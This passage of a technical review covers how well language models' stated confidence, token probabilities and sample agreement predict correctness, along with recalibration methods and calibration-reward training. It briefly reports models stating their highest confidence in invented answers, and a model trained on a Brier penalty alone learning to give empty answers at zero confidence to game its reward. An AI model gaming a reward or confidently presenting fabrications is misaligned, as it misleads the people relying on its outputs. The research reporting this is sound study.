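DeepSeek's P(True) ranked answers well, but its values were too low, averaging 0.78 when 91% of the answers were right. Agreement between samples did worst because the models repeated their mistakes. All three new samples matched the original answer in four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight.

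The AUROCs are rough because there are so few errors. Each of DeepSeek's nine wrong answers accounts for a ninth of its AUROC, so moving one of them from the bottom of the ranking to the top would lower the AUROC by 0.11. The advantage over agreement is large enough to take seriously, but 0.956 could easily have been 0.90 on a different hundred questions.

Stated confidence matches accuracy much less closely on harder questions. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee tested small models on 500 questions from each of five benchmarks, using five prompt variants. On MMLU-Pro, the hardest of the five, the main five models (three to eight billion parameters) answered 16% to 29% of the questions correctly, and their stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points higher than their accuracy. Stated confidence had an ECE of 0.61 to 0.78, compared with 0.09 to 0.50 for token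 probability. On the four easier benchmarks, neither signal was consistently better calibrated.

Larger models have the same problem. Kumaran measured confidence in four models that answered directly, including GPT-4o and a Qwen 3 model with 235 billion parameters, on MMLU-Pro and on multiple-choice questions derived from the factual benchmark SimpleQA. AUROC ranged from 0.62 to 0.80 for token probability and from 0.51 to 0.68 for stated numeric confidence. Gemma 4 31B gave a confidence of 100 on more than 98% of its MMLU-Pro answers.

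In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how closely stated confidence follows token probability in 30 open models, using eight classification tasks with up to 200 questions each. Across the questions in a task, the correlation averaged only 0.135. It rose to 0.48 when they averaged each signal within each combination of model, task and prompt, then compared those averages. Combinations with high token probabilities therefore tend to have high stated confidence, but that doesn't help anyone pick out the doubtful answers within a batch.

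The correlation of 0.135 doesn't show which signal is wrong, and it is low partly because the values vary so little. If nearly every token probability is close to 1 and nearly every stated confidence is 9 or 10 out of 10, the two signals can't correlate strongly, however good they are. Zhang and colleagues found that models whose stated confidence varied more tended to have higher correlations, but also larger gaps between the two values.

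Even an imperfect stated confidence can carry some information that agreement among sampled answers lacks. In a small test, Zhang and colleagues sampled 16 answers per question from GPT-4.1 nano. A plain majority vote was right 73.1% of the time, and a vote weighted by the model's stated confidence, from 0 to 10, was right 78.3% of the time. The prompt for the plain vote didn't ask for a confidence score, so the change of prompt may account for some of the gain.

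### Questions that invite invention

An AUROC below 0.5 means that wrong answers tend to get higher confidence than right ones. Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, report values of 0.28 to 0.36 for the stated confidence of four small open models. The topics included ordinary facts, facts that sound implausible, and things that don't exist, such as a syndrome with a made-up name. The models stated the highest confidence in plausible answers they had made up.

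If this result holds up, it matters for any record with required fields, because a model that has to fill in a value missing from the input is in much the same position. But Mason and Anand describe only the kinds of question in this test, not how many there were. The result also depends on the mix of questions. A model could be well calibrated on ordinary facts and still have an AUROC below 0.5 on a test full of imaginary syndromes, so the result doesn't show that high confidence is a sign of error in general.

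The paper proposes entropy as a replacement, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. In a separate experiment with 200 questions, half of them unanswerable, entropy had a pooled AUROC of 0.757 for separating answerable questions from unanswerable ones, which is not quite the same as separating right answers from wrong ones. The paper also contradicts itself, describing the entropy of fabricated answers as high in one place and low in another. The models wrote invented citations fluently and with lower entropy than real ones, so a signal that works across a whole test can still be misleading for one kind of field.

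### Confidence in extracted fields

Few studies test confidence separately for each field, as a structured record requires. *Beyond Logprobs* (Kumar, 2026) tested GPT-4o on 267 invoice fields, and the model got 26.6% of them wrong. Kumar works for a company that processes financial documents and was also testing a new method against these three signals.

| Signal | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
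| Token probability | 0.705 | 0.245 | 0.253 |
| Stated confidence | 0.692 | 0.163 | 0.213 |
| Agreement among five samples | 0.744 | 0.075 | 0.183 |

The differences in AUROC rest on about 71 wrong fields and may be due to chance. The Brier scores are more informative. Assigning every field a confidence of 0.734, the overall accuracy, would give a Brier score of 0.195, which is better than the scores for token probability and stated confidence but worse than the score for agreement.

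Kumar also reports that nearly every field passes a threshold of 0.5 on all three signals. This is mostly because the threshold is too low. An AUROC of 0.7 means the values separate right fields from wrong ones to some extent, and a company would normally set a much higher threshold.

A model that misreads a smudged digit may be entirely confident in the wrong digit. Much of the information missing from the model's confidence was in the document. Kumar trained classifiers on 1,072 labelled fields, and one that used only features from the text-recognition software, such as how clearly it had read the relevant words, reached an AUROC of 0.896.

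A record is correct only if every field in it is correct, so a model can score high on fields and low on records. *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* (Goh and Mueller, 2026) reports tests of five models extracting data from four sets of documents. On a task with 56 types of personal information, GPT-5 got 97.9% of the fields right but only 46% of the complete records. If errors were independent, 97.9% accuracy on each of 56 fields would give 30%, so the errors must cluster in some documents. Averaging the field confidences can overstate confidence in the whole record. With field scores of 0.99, 0.03, 0.16 and 0.98, the mean is 0.54, although the record almost certainly contains an error.

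Goh and Mueller combine field scores with the harmonic mean, which gives small values the most influence and comes to 0.10 here. This is one part of a method from Cleanlab, their employer, that uses five calls to a checking model. In their tests, the method detected errors better than token probabilities or a simple request to rate the output. They measured only ranking, so a score of 0.9 may not mean a 90% chance of being right. They also found that asking the checking model about each field in a separate call, which can be done without Cleanlab's product, worked better than having it rate all fields at once but required many more calls.

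### Asking again about the same answer

A model's confidence in the same answer can change with the wording of the prompt. Meyer and colleagues kept each trivia answer fixed and asked for P(True) in two other ways, as a paraphrase and as the probability that the answer was *wrong*, which they subtracted from 1. The values moved by 0.043 to 0.084 on average. Between 4 and 9 of the 99 answers crossed a threshold of 0.8, depending on the model and the prompt. If a company sent answers below 0.8 to a reviewer, the wording would, at those rates, change whether 40 to 90 of every 1,000 answers were reviewed.

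Some of that movement may be ordinary randomness, since Meyer and colleagues didn't repeat the original prompt word for word. DeepSeek ran at temperature 0, which limits randomness, but Sonnet didn't accept a temperature setting.

Irrelevant features of the text also affect confidence. Zhang and colleagues added criticism, approval or unrelated text to their prompts, and all three raised stated confidence while weakening its correlation with token probability. Kim and Kang gave models correct answers in two accepted spellings. Confidence was on average 0.114 higher for the benchmark's main spelling than for an alternative, about twice the 0.056 difference between correct answers and plausible wrong ones.

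### Why the studies disagree

Task difficulty explains much of the spread in ECE. A model that always writes 0.95 has an ECE of 0.04 on a set of questions where 91% of its answers are right, and the same model has an ECE of 0.75 on a harder set where 20% are right. Difficulty explains the spread in AUROC less directly, but answers to a trivia set that mixes famous and obscure facts are probably easier to rank than answers to an exam on which every question is hard.

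Model size also matters. Tao and colleagues compared Qwen3 models trained in similar ways and found that those with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters were often little better than chance at telling which answers were right. Larger models did better, but the gains shrank as size increased. Stated confidence was also a weak guide to accuracy in the largest models Kumaran tested, so size alone doesn't explain the trivia result.

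The evidence on later training conflicts. Tao and colleagues found that it improved both ECE and AUROC in Qwen3. Zhang and colleagues found that average ECE was worse in instruction-tuned models (0.287) than in base models (0.191). The two studies used different tasks, models and prompts, and Zhang and colleagues gave worked examples only to the base models. Neither result can be assumed to hold for a new model.

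Wrong labels can make a good confidence field look bad. Automatic scoring marked 14 of DeepSeek's first 100 trivia answers as wrong. Meyer and colleagues found that four of these were right and that one question had no agreed answer, which left nine errors. One rejected answer was "Hazell", where the benchmark's answer was "James Hazell". If the four right answers had been counted as wrong, and their confidence had been typical of right answers, DeepSeek's AUROC would have been about 0.82 instead of 0.956. Meyer and colleagues checked only the answers marked wrong, so any wrong answers that the scoring accepted still count as right.

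Scoring software can cause larger errors. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee asked models to reason before answering a science test, and average measured accuracy fell from 80% to 14% because the scoring program read the first character of each response as the answer. When they had the models add a final answer letter to the same reasoning, measured accuracy rose to 81%. Karmakar and Chatterjee also computed the ECE of token probability before and after rescaling the probabilities of the valid answers to sum to 1. Papers report both versions under the same name, but the two differed by 0.149 on average.

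Whether token probability predicts correctness better than stated confidence can depend on the prompt used to compute the token probability. Kim and Kang tested five models with seven to nine billion parameters on four question sets. They kept each answer, its stated confidence and its label fixed, and changed only the text that preceded the answer when they computed its token probability. Token probability had an average AUROC of 0.568 when the answer followed the bare question and 0.757 when it followed the prompt that had originally produced it. Stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.702 in both cases, so it outperformed token probability only when the answer followed the bare question.

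The average token probability of the same answers also rose, from 0.15 to 0.73. Most of the change in AUROC came from the instruction to reply with only a short answer, probably because a chat model tends to answer a bare question in a full sentence, which makes a one-word answer improbable whether or not it is right. The signal with the better ECE changed in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, with statistical support for both results. Studies that don't report this choice may therefore contradict each other even if neither contains a mistake.

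Kim and Kang recommend reading the token probability under the prompt that produced the answer. For a record, that prompt is the actual request, including its schema. They tested short answers without reasoning and confirmed the effect in models of up to 72 billion parameters.

### What to measure before trusting a field

Since results carry over so poorly, the test should use the buyer's own documents, with the same model, prompt and schema as in production. It should report results for each field separately, because a model may be reliable on order numbers and poor on due dates. Someone should check the labels by hand, including a sample of the answers the scoring accepted.

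The first step is to look at the values, because a field that is almost always 0.95, or often null, won't help the company choose which records to review. If the values vary, the next step is to compute accuracy at each common value and above the threshold the company plans to use. A hundred checked answers at 0.95 are enough to reveal a large error. If 85 are right, the 95% confidence interval for accuracy runs from 0.77 to 0.91, all of it below 0.95. A sample of that size is too small to distinguish an accuracy of 0.95 from 0.97.

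AUROC measures how well the field ranks correct answers above wrong ones. It should be reported with the number of wrong answers, because each one accounts for up to 0.11 of the AUROC when there are nine, but only up to 0.02 when there are 50. The Brier score should be compared with the score of a constant forecast equal to the overall accuracy. If the field scores worse than the constant forecast, it may still rank answers usefully, but its numbers should be corrected before they are used to calculate expected loss.

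Asking again about a few hundred records, with the same prompt and with a paraphrase, shows how many cross the threshold each time. The same sample can show whether agreement among three or five answers detects enough additional errors to justify the extra calls. The sample should include documents that lack the requested value, since a test using only complete invoices can't reveal high confidence in invented values.

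An event probability such as the supplier's 0.03 needs a separate test against actual deliveries. If each of 100 orders has a 0.03 chance of being late, anything from zero to six late orders would be unremarkable, so the buyer needs many more orders to tell 0.03 from 0.05. With 1,000 orders, the expected numbers of late orders are 30 and 50, a difference that chance alone would seldom produce.

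## Correcting confidence values without retraining the model

If only 85% of the dates that a model marks 0.95 are right, software can replace each 0.95 with 0.85. This is called *recalibration*, and it uses a rule, or map, to convert stated probabilities into corrected ones. The rule is learned from old records and their outcomes, and requires no access to the model.

### From past records to a corrected record

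Correction starts with past records whose outcomes someone has checked, which should come from the same model, prompt and kind of document as the records that need correcting. Shen (2026) tested eleven small models on school science questions and on questions that invite common misconceptions in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*. The average calibration error (ECE) was 0.072 after a separate correction for each model and task, 0.155 after one correction per task, and 0.157 after one correction shared by all models and tasks.

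A map fitted to one model can make another model's calibration much worse. In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) fitted maps to the token probabilities of Qwen3-4B on school mathematics problems, then applied them to Llama-3.1-8B on the same problems. Llama's ECE rose by 0.46 or 0.66, depending on the type of map. When they fitted a map to the right model and task, 50 checked answers were often enough for a large improvement. Harder problems needed fewer because they produce more high-confidence errors to learn from. By contrast, 50 answers with a confidence of 0.99 may include no errors.

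After fitting the map, the developer tests it on later records not used for fitting. Records about the same order should all go in either the fitting set or the test set. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) reports that its calibration results may be optimistic, because forecasts of the same question made on other dates stayed in the fitting data.

In the previous section's example of 200 due dates, 85 of the 100 marked 0.95 were right, as were 55 of the 100 marked 0.60, so the map turns 0.95 into 0.85 and 0.60 into 0.55. If 88 of the 100 dates marked 0.95 and 52 of the 100 marked 0.60 are right in the next batch of 200, the map lowers that batch's ECE from 0.075 to 0.03 and its Brier score from 0.183 to 0.179, so it is worth using.

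If recalibration doesn't improve the scores, the raw values should be kept. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the calibration error of stated confidence before and after recalibration for three models on seven datasets. The error fell in 19 of the 21 cases. In the two where it rose, it had started below 0.02, which left little to correct.

The last step is to apply the map and recompute every field that depends on the corrected value. Suppose it turns the supplier's 0.03 into 0.08. The answer is still "no", but the correctness probability falls from 0.97 to 0.92 and the expected loss rises from $300 to $800. The phrase "almost no chance", which covers 1% to 5%, no longer fits. The count of past orders stays the same. (A probability near 0.5 can also cross it, and then the answer changes too.)

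Correcting the probability also requires changing any range around it. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* corrects the mean of a beta distribution and leaves the sum α + β unchanged. For the buyer with long records, Beta(3, 97) would become Beta(8, 92), and the standard deviation would grow from 0.017 to 0.027. The software should also store the raw value, because the developer will need it to refit the map.

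### Four kinds of map

*Platt scaling* multiplies the log-odds of the stated confidence *c* by a slope *a* and adds an offset *b*:

$$c' = \sigma\big(a\,\text{logit}(c) + b\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The software picks the *a* and *b* that give the past records the best log score. For the 200 dates, *a* is 0.604 and *b* is −0.044. A slope *a* below 1 pulls values toward 0.5, and the offset *b* moves them all up or down. Values of exactly 0 or 1 must be capped first.

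*Temperature scaling* has no offset and a single parameter *T*:

$$c' = \sigma\big(\text{logit}(c)/T\big)$$

For the 200 dates, *T* is 1.71. This *T* is separate from the temperature setting that controls how randomly a model picks tokens. A positive *T* cannot move a value across 0.5. Shen proves that, as a result, if a model's confidence is always above 0.5 and its accuracy is below 0.5, its ECE stays above 0.5 minus the accuracy for any positive *T*. Qwen2.5-0.5B answered 22.4% of the misconception questions correctly, so temperature scaling could not bring its ECE below 0.276. Temperature scaling gave an ECE of 0.283, and Platt scaling, which also has an offset, gave 0.060.

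*Histogram binning* sorts the past records into bins and replaces each confidence with the accuracy of its bin:

$$c' = \frac{\text{right answers in the bin}}{\text{all answers in the bin}}$$

*Isotonic regression* finds the non-decreasing step function *f* that minimizes the squared error $\sum_i (f(c_i) - y_i)^2$, where *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A short procedure does this:

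```
blocks = one block per stated value, in increasing order
while a block has a higher accuracy than the next block:
    merge the two
    accuracy = right answers / all answers in the merged block
```

Suppose the model had also marked 50 dates 0.90, and 44 of them were right. Their accuracy would be 0.88, higher than the 0.85 for dates marked 0.95, so the procedure would merge the two blocks and change both confidence values to 129/150 = 0.86.

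The table shows the results of applying the four maps, fitted to the original 200 dates, to two values in the data and two new ones. The histogram has bins 0.1 wide.

| Stated confidence | Platt | Temperature | Histogram | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 0.80 (new) | 0.69 | 0.69 | No data | Between 0.55 and 0.85 |
| 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 0.99 (new) | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

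The maps nearly agree where there are data, but elsewhere they depend on assumptions. The 200 dates don't show whether 0.94 or 0.85 is the better correction for 0.99.

### Which map suits which values

With a few hundred records or fewer, Platt scaling is the safest choice. *Probability calibration*, a guide from the software library scikit-learn, says that isotonic regression matches or beats Platt scaling only with more than about 1,000 samples and tends to overfit small sets. Zhao and colleagues compared all four methods on the stated confidence of their two small models. In four tests with a raw ECE of 0.176 to 0.568, Platt scaling reduced it to between 0.008 and 0.036, and isotonic regression to between 0.054 and 0.078. Histogram binning was erratic and in one test raised the ECE from 0.176 to 0.232. Shen, who fitted on 200 questions, found isotonic regression about as good as Platt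 scaling, perhaps because stated confidence takes so few values that there is little to overfit.

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that temperature scaling was generally the best method for calibrating image classifiers. It works less well for the confidence that language models state, because they often state high confidence when their accuracy is below 50%.

When the values cluster, say at 0.90, 0.95 and 1.00, the simplest method is to give each value its own bin, provided that about a hundred answers have been checked for each. Isotonic regression may merge such clusters. In Shen's tests, it reduced the number of distinct confidence levels from an average of 20.2 to 5.3, and sometimes to one. With only one level, a company can't set a threshold for choosing which answers to review.

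Probabilities near zero are the hardest to correct. If a model gives 40 orders a 0.01 probability of being late and none is late, histogram binning and isotonic regression can both return exactly 0. *Pinocchio* (2026) avoids this by keeping isotonic output between 0.01 and 0.99, but a buyer then can't distinguish 0.001 from 0.01. Platt scaling on log-odds keeps small values distinct. With a slope of 0.6, it turns a tenfold difference in odds into a fourfold one. Some software applies Platt's formula to the raw probability instead, as σ(*Ap* + *B*). With *A* = 5, the corrected odds for 0.001 and 0.01 would differ by less than 5%. Even the log-odds version extrapolates near zero unless the past records include enough rare events.

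The direction of the correction also varies. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports that language models hedge, for instance by writing 0.6 when the true probability is 0.85. Its system therefore moves forecasts away from 0.5, with a slope of √3. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, applied the same slope to forecasts by GPT-5.1, and the Brier score got 1.7% worse. It is therefore better to fit a slope for each system than to reuse one that helped another.

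### Why recalibration doesn't help find the wrong answers

Temperature scaling and Platt scaling with a positive slope are strictly increasing maps. If one answer has a higher confidence than another, it still does after scaling, and equal values stay equal. AUROC depends only on this ranking, so neither method can change it.

Staff with time to check 100 of the 200 dates would pick the same 100 with or without the correction and find the same 45 errors. The map changes how many dates they decide to check. If review is worthwhile above a 10% chance of error, as in the earlier example, they would skip a date at its original confidence of 0.95 but review it at the corrected 0.85.

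A well-calibrated confidence field can therefore be nearly useless for sorting. For each of 22 combinations of model and task, Shen looked for a confidence threshold above which the error rate was below 20%, with 95% statistical confidence. Only three combinations had such a threshold, and none had one for an error rate of 10%.

Isotonic regression can shift AUROC slightly, because merging values creates ties. A Platt map with a negative slope reverses the ranking. Ma and colleagues got a slope of −0.30 in one fit of P(True), the model's judgment of its own answer. A developer who gets a negative slope should discard the map, because there is no useful relation between confidence and accuracy in the sample.

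A correction can improve the ranking only if it uses other information. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* gives each source of questions its own offset δ<sub>*s*</sub>:

$$p' = \sigma\big(a\,\text{logit}(p) + b + \delta_s\big)$$

The fitting adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared offsets, so a source with little data stays close to the common map. The buyer could use one offset per supplier. Two orders from different suppliers, each with a stated probability of 0.10, would then get different corrected values if one supplier is late more often than forecast.

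### Recalibrated fields can contradict each other

Correcting two complementary probabilities separately can make them inconsistent, even when each correction is right on average for its own field. Suppose a record has one probability for "on time" and another for "late", from separate calls, and a developer fits a calibration map to each. In 200 past orders, the model always gave 0.05 for "late". It gave 0.95 for "on time" in 100 of them, of which 15 arrived late, and 0.99 in the other 100, of which 5 arrived late. The "on time" map changes 0.95 to 0.85, because 85 of those 100 orders arrived on time. The "late" map changes 0.05 to 0.10, because 20 of the 200 orders arrived late. A record with 0.95 and 0.05, which summed to 1, now has 0.85 and 0.10, which sum to 0.95.

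Correcting both fields with the same map can still leave them inconsistent. Platt scaling with a slope of 1 and an offset of −0.5 turns 0.95 into 0.92 and 0.05 into 0.03, which sum to 0.95. Without an offset, two values that summed to 1 still do, but a longer list does not. For example, a slope of √3 turns 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 into 0.50, 0.19 and 0.08, which sum to 0.77. When Yuan and colleagues applied that slope to each forecast separately, violations of the rule that the probabilities of exclusive outcomes sum to 1 grew by 28%.

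For a yes/no event, the remedy is to recalibrate one probability and compute the rest from it. If the "on time" field did better on the test records, the corrected record has 0.85 for "on time" and 0.15 for "late".

For a list of exclusive outcomes, temperature scaling can correct all the values together:

$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

With *T* = 2, the list 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 becomes 0.42, 0.32 and 0.26, which sums to 1. Standard software may be designed to take the raw scores from which a classifier computes its probabilities. Wang, Szarvas and colleagues (2024) show in *Calibrating Verbalized Probabilities for Large Language Models* that if it is given stated probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 instead, it treats them as scores and converts them to 0.73 and 0.27 before making any correction. On film reviews, the fitted temperature was 0.31, which sharpens the values, although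 the model was overconfident. Taking the logarithm of each probability before running the software solves the problem and gives the formula above.

Another option, which scikit-learn uses for isotonic and Platt maps, is to correct each outcome separately and then divide each value by their sum. That would turn 0.85 and 0.10 into 0.89 and 0.11. The values then add up to 1, but neither matches the past rate for its field.

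Yuan and colleagues compared ways of reconciling forecasts on 1,587 questions, for which another model had written related questions. GPT-5.1 forecast each question separately, with web search. Moving each set of forecasts to the nearest consistent set (0.875 and 0.125 for the pair above) removed every violation and improved the Brier score by 2.8%. Asking GPT-5.1 to reconcile the numbers also removed the violations but made the Brier score 4.0% worse. A smaller model trained to read the forecasts and the reasoning behind them improved the score by 9.3% and cut violations by 82% to 90%. Without the reasoning, it improved the score by only 2.7%.

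The trained model may not be more accurate than an average of several runs. Averaging ten runs of the forecaster improved the Brier score by 6.6%, and the difference between that and the trained model's 9.3% could be chance. Averaging left far more contradictions, but a buyer can remove them without any training by moving the averaged results to the nearest consistent set.

### A calibrator that learns from outcomes and human forecasts

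The maps above take only a number as input. Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, built a calibrator that also takes the question. It is a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, with added layers that output a beta distribution over the event probability. The forecasting model stays unchanged, so it can be a closed model.

The calibrator assumes that nature first draws a probability *p* from the distribution, and that the event then happens with probability *p*:

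$$p \sim \text{Beta}(\alpha, \beta), \qquad y \sim \text{Bernoulli}(p)$$

The mean of the beta distribution, μ = α/(α+β), is the corrected forecast of the chance that the event happens, and the variance measures second-order uncertainty. In practice, the calibrator outputs a weighted mixture of five beta distributions, which can represent divided opinion.

Its training loss has two parts. The first is the log score of the mean. This part can't teach the calibrator how wide the distribution should be, because Beta(30, 20) and Beta(3, 2) both have a mean of 0.6 and get the same score. The second part therefore compares the distribution with a histogram of human forecasts for the same question. If *h*<sub>*k*</sub> is the share of human forecasts in bin *k*, and *q*<sub>*k*</sub> is the probability the distribution assigns to that bin, the loss is

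$$\sum_k h_k \ln\frac{h_k}{q_k}$$

It is smallest when the two agree, so the calibrator learns a narrow distribution where people agree and a wide one where they don't.

The human forecasts came from the forecasting site Metaculus and the prediction market Polymarket. Polymarket publishes prices, not individual forecasts, so Dai and colleagues built its histograms from prices over time. Those histograms therefore measure how much the price moved. They trained on 7,824 questions that resolved before April 2025 and tested on 1,614 that resolved from August 2025 to January 2026. The table gives the results for forecasts by Claude Sonnet 4.

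| Method | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | 0.104 | 0.146 | 0.723 |
| Average of three forecasts | 0.100 | 0.143 | 0.736 |
| Platt scaling | 0.034 | 0.129 | 0.723 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.038 | 0.129 | 0.724 |
| Calibrator, outcomes only | 0.036 | 0.128 | 0.732 |
| Calibrator, outcomes and human forecasts | 0.027 | 0.125 | 0.742 |

Platt scaling, which takes a few lines of code, achieved most of the improvement in ECE and Brier score. It left AUROC unchanged because it doesn't change the order of the forecasts. The calibrator could raise AUROC because it reads the question and can treat two forecasts of 0.10 differently. The calibrator's lead in ECE is small, given that its results varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.006 and that isotonic regression had a lower ECE for two of the seven forecasting models. Dai and colleagues also applied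 Platt's formula to the raw probability, so the log-odds version might have done better than the results in the table.

The test questions make all these scores look better than they are. The outcome was "No" for 83% of them, so a constant forecast of 0.17 would have beaten Claude's stated probabilities, with a Brier score of 0.141. Every method probably learned in part to lower its forecasts.

That would explain the results on 3,208 questions from another prediction market, Kalshi. Platt scaling raised the ECE of Qwen3-32B's forecasts from 0.097 to 0.148 and isotonic regression raised it to 0.141, while the calibrator lowered it to 0.059. A map that has learned to shift every forecast down will make forecasts worse where more of the events happen, but a calibrator that takes the question text as input has some chance of detecting that the questions are different. Even so, the calibrator's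 Brier score on Kalshi was 0.228, not much better than the 0.25 from answering 0.5 every time.

### Whether confidence in a probability predicts its error

Dai and colleagues also tested the kind of pair found in the supplier record, if the 0.95 is read as confidence in the 0.03. They asked models for the probability of an event and then for their confidence in that probability, from 0 ("no confidence") to 1 ("extremely confident"). They ranked the forecasts by confidence and plotted the Brier score along the ranking.

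Forecasts in which a model stated higher confidence did not reliably have lower errors. The spread of repeated forecasts (three for Claude Sonnet 4 and ten for most other models) was a better guide to error, though it distinguished less well among the most uncertain forecasts. The calibrator's variance tracked error most consistently.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the confidence field. Even a perfectly calibrated forecast of *p* has an expected Brier score of *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 at 0.5 and 0.03 at 0.03. A model that is rightly certain that a fair coin has a 0.5 chance of landing heads will have high confidence and a high Brier score. The variance of a beta distribution has the opposite advantage. It equals

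$$\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{\alpha+\beta+1}$$

so it would rise and fall with the expected Brier score even if α + β were the same for every question and held no information about second-order confidence. The spread of repeated forecasts may benefit in a similar way, since forecasts near 0 or 1 have less room to vary.

The result is still a good reason not to treat a high value in the confidence field as a sign of a small forecast error. The spread of repeated forecasts is a better signal if the buyer can afford them. It costs less to estimate the spread from the numbers the model might have written in a single answer. *Leveraging Log Probabilities in Language Models to Forecast Future Events* (Soru and Marshall, 2025) weights each possible number by its token probability and takes the mean and standard deviation. If "0.95" has a token probability of 0.6 and "0.9" has 0.3, the mean is 0.933 and the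 standard deviation is 0.024. After recalibration on past outcomes, the paper's forecasts had a Brier score of 0.186, against 0.236 for plain GPT-4o. But the test had only 72 forecasts, and the system also searched the news, so the gain may have little to do with the spread.

A fairer test of the confidence field would compare forecasts with about the same probability. The buyer could take 2,000 orders with a stated probability near 0.03 and split them into halves by confidence. If 3% of the orders in the high-confidence half and 8% in the other half arrived late, the field would help show which estimates to trust, and the buyer could fit a separate map for each half. If orders in both halves arrived late equally often, the buyer could drop the field.

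## Training a model to state calibrated confidence

Training changes the confidence the model writes, so it can improve both calibration and how well the confidence ranks answers. A recalibration map, which corrects the number after the model has written it, usually can't improve the ranking. Training requires access to the model's weights and a set of questions with known answers.

Knowing the right answer doesn't tell a trainer how confident the model should have been. If a model reads a due date from a contract, checking the date shows whether it is right, but not whether the model should have stated a confidence of 0.70 or 0.95. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained GPT-3 to state its confidence, using the model's average accuracy on a group of similar questions as the target. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) object in *ConfTuner* that this treats every question in a group as equally hard.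 A model that reads 70% of due dates correctly would learn to state 0.70 for both a clean printed contract and a smudged scan.

More recent methods score each stated confidence against whether that answer was right, so they don't need a target confidence. They use a proper scoring rule, which gives the model the best average score when it states its actual chance of being right.

### Why rewarding only right answers leaves a model overconfident

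Developers often use reinforcement learning to teach models to reason. The model answers a question many times, a program scores each response, and training makes the high-scoring responses more likely. The usual score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. An answer with probability *p* of being right scores *p* on average, whether the model states a confidence of 0.10 or 0.99. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) points out that this scoring does not penalize a model for being confident when it is wrong.

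The reward also favours guessing, because an answer with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" earns 0. It affects token probabilities more directly, because the best strategy, as with the biased coin, is to give the most likely answer every time. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) concludes that a model trained this way will probably be overconfident.

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on stated confidence by training Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from two different paragraphs. With the usual reward, accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%, but stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance, and an ECE of 0.37. Accuracy (0.63) and overconfidence (0.37) add up to 1, so the model was giving almost every answer a confidence near 1.

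That result alone doesn't show that training made the confidence worse. The ECE was 0.53 before training and fell because accuracy rose. Six other question sets are better evidence, because accuracy on them hardly changed (53.3% before and 53.9% after) while ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46. With a newer model, Qwen3-8B, the ECE on those sets rose only from 0.28 to 0.29. Rewarding right answers therefore leaves a model overconfident, and sometimes makes it more so.

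### The RLCR reward

Damani and colleagues call their alternative RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong, and a confidence *c*. With *y* as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is correctness minus the Brier penalty:

$$R = y - (c - y)^2$$

A right answer earns 1 − (1 − *c*)² and a wrong one earns −*c*². If the answer is right with probability *p*, the expected reward is

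$$p\left[1-(1-c)^2\right] - (1-p)\,c^2 = 2pc - c^2 = p^2 - (c-p)^2$$

The last form shows both incentives. The term (*c* − *p*)² lowers the expected reward whenever *c* differs from *p*. When *c* = *p*, the term is zero and the expected reward is *p*², which increases with *p*.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Expected reward when *p* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.45 |
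| 0.70 | 0.91 | −0.49 | 0.49 |
| 0.95 | 1.00 | −0.90 | 0.43 |

Because the best expected reward, *p*², increases with *p*, the model also gains by choosing its most likely answer. If "12 June" has a 0.7 chance of being the right due date and "21 June" has a 0.2 chance, the best expected reward is 0.49 for "12 June" and 0.04 for "21 June".

The model has little incentive to attempt hard questions, though. If it has a 10% chance of answering correctly and reports 10% confidence, it receives 0.01 on average, compared with 0.1 under the usual reward.

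### When a wrong answer earns more

The correctness term is essential. With the Brier penalty alone, an answer with an honest confidence of *p* receives an average reward of −*p*(1 − *p*), or −0.21 when *p* is 0.7, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 receives a higher reward of 0. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the penalty alone, it learned to give empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, which made it perfectly calibrated but left it with zero accuracy.

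To see which scoring rules are safe, let *S*(*c*, *y*) be the penalty under any proper scoring rule and λ the reward for a right answer. A model that states its true chance of being right earns

$$W(p) = \lambda p - p\,S(p,1) - (1-p)\,S(p,0)$$

It gains by choosing likelier answers only if *W* never falls as *p* rises. A small change in confidence has no first-order effect on the expected penalty at its minimum, so the slope is simply

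$$W'(p) = \lambda - \left[S(p,1) - S(p,0)\right]$$

The bracket is the extra penalty for being right instead of wrong at confidence *p*, and must never exceed λ. For the Brier penalty, it equals (1 − *p*)² − *p*² = 1 − 2*p*, which is at most 1, so λ = 1 is enough. For the log score, it is ln((1 − *p*)/*p*), which grows without limit as *p* approaches 0, so no fixed λ is large enough. The proof by Damani and colleagues therefore requires a bounded rule.

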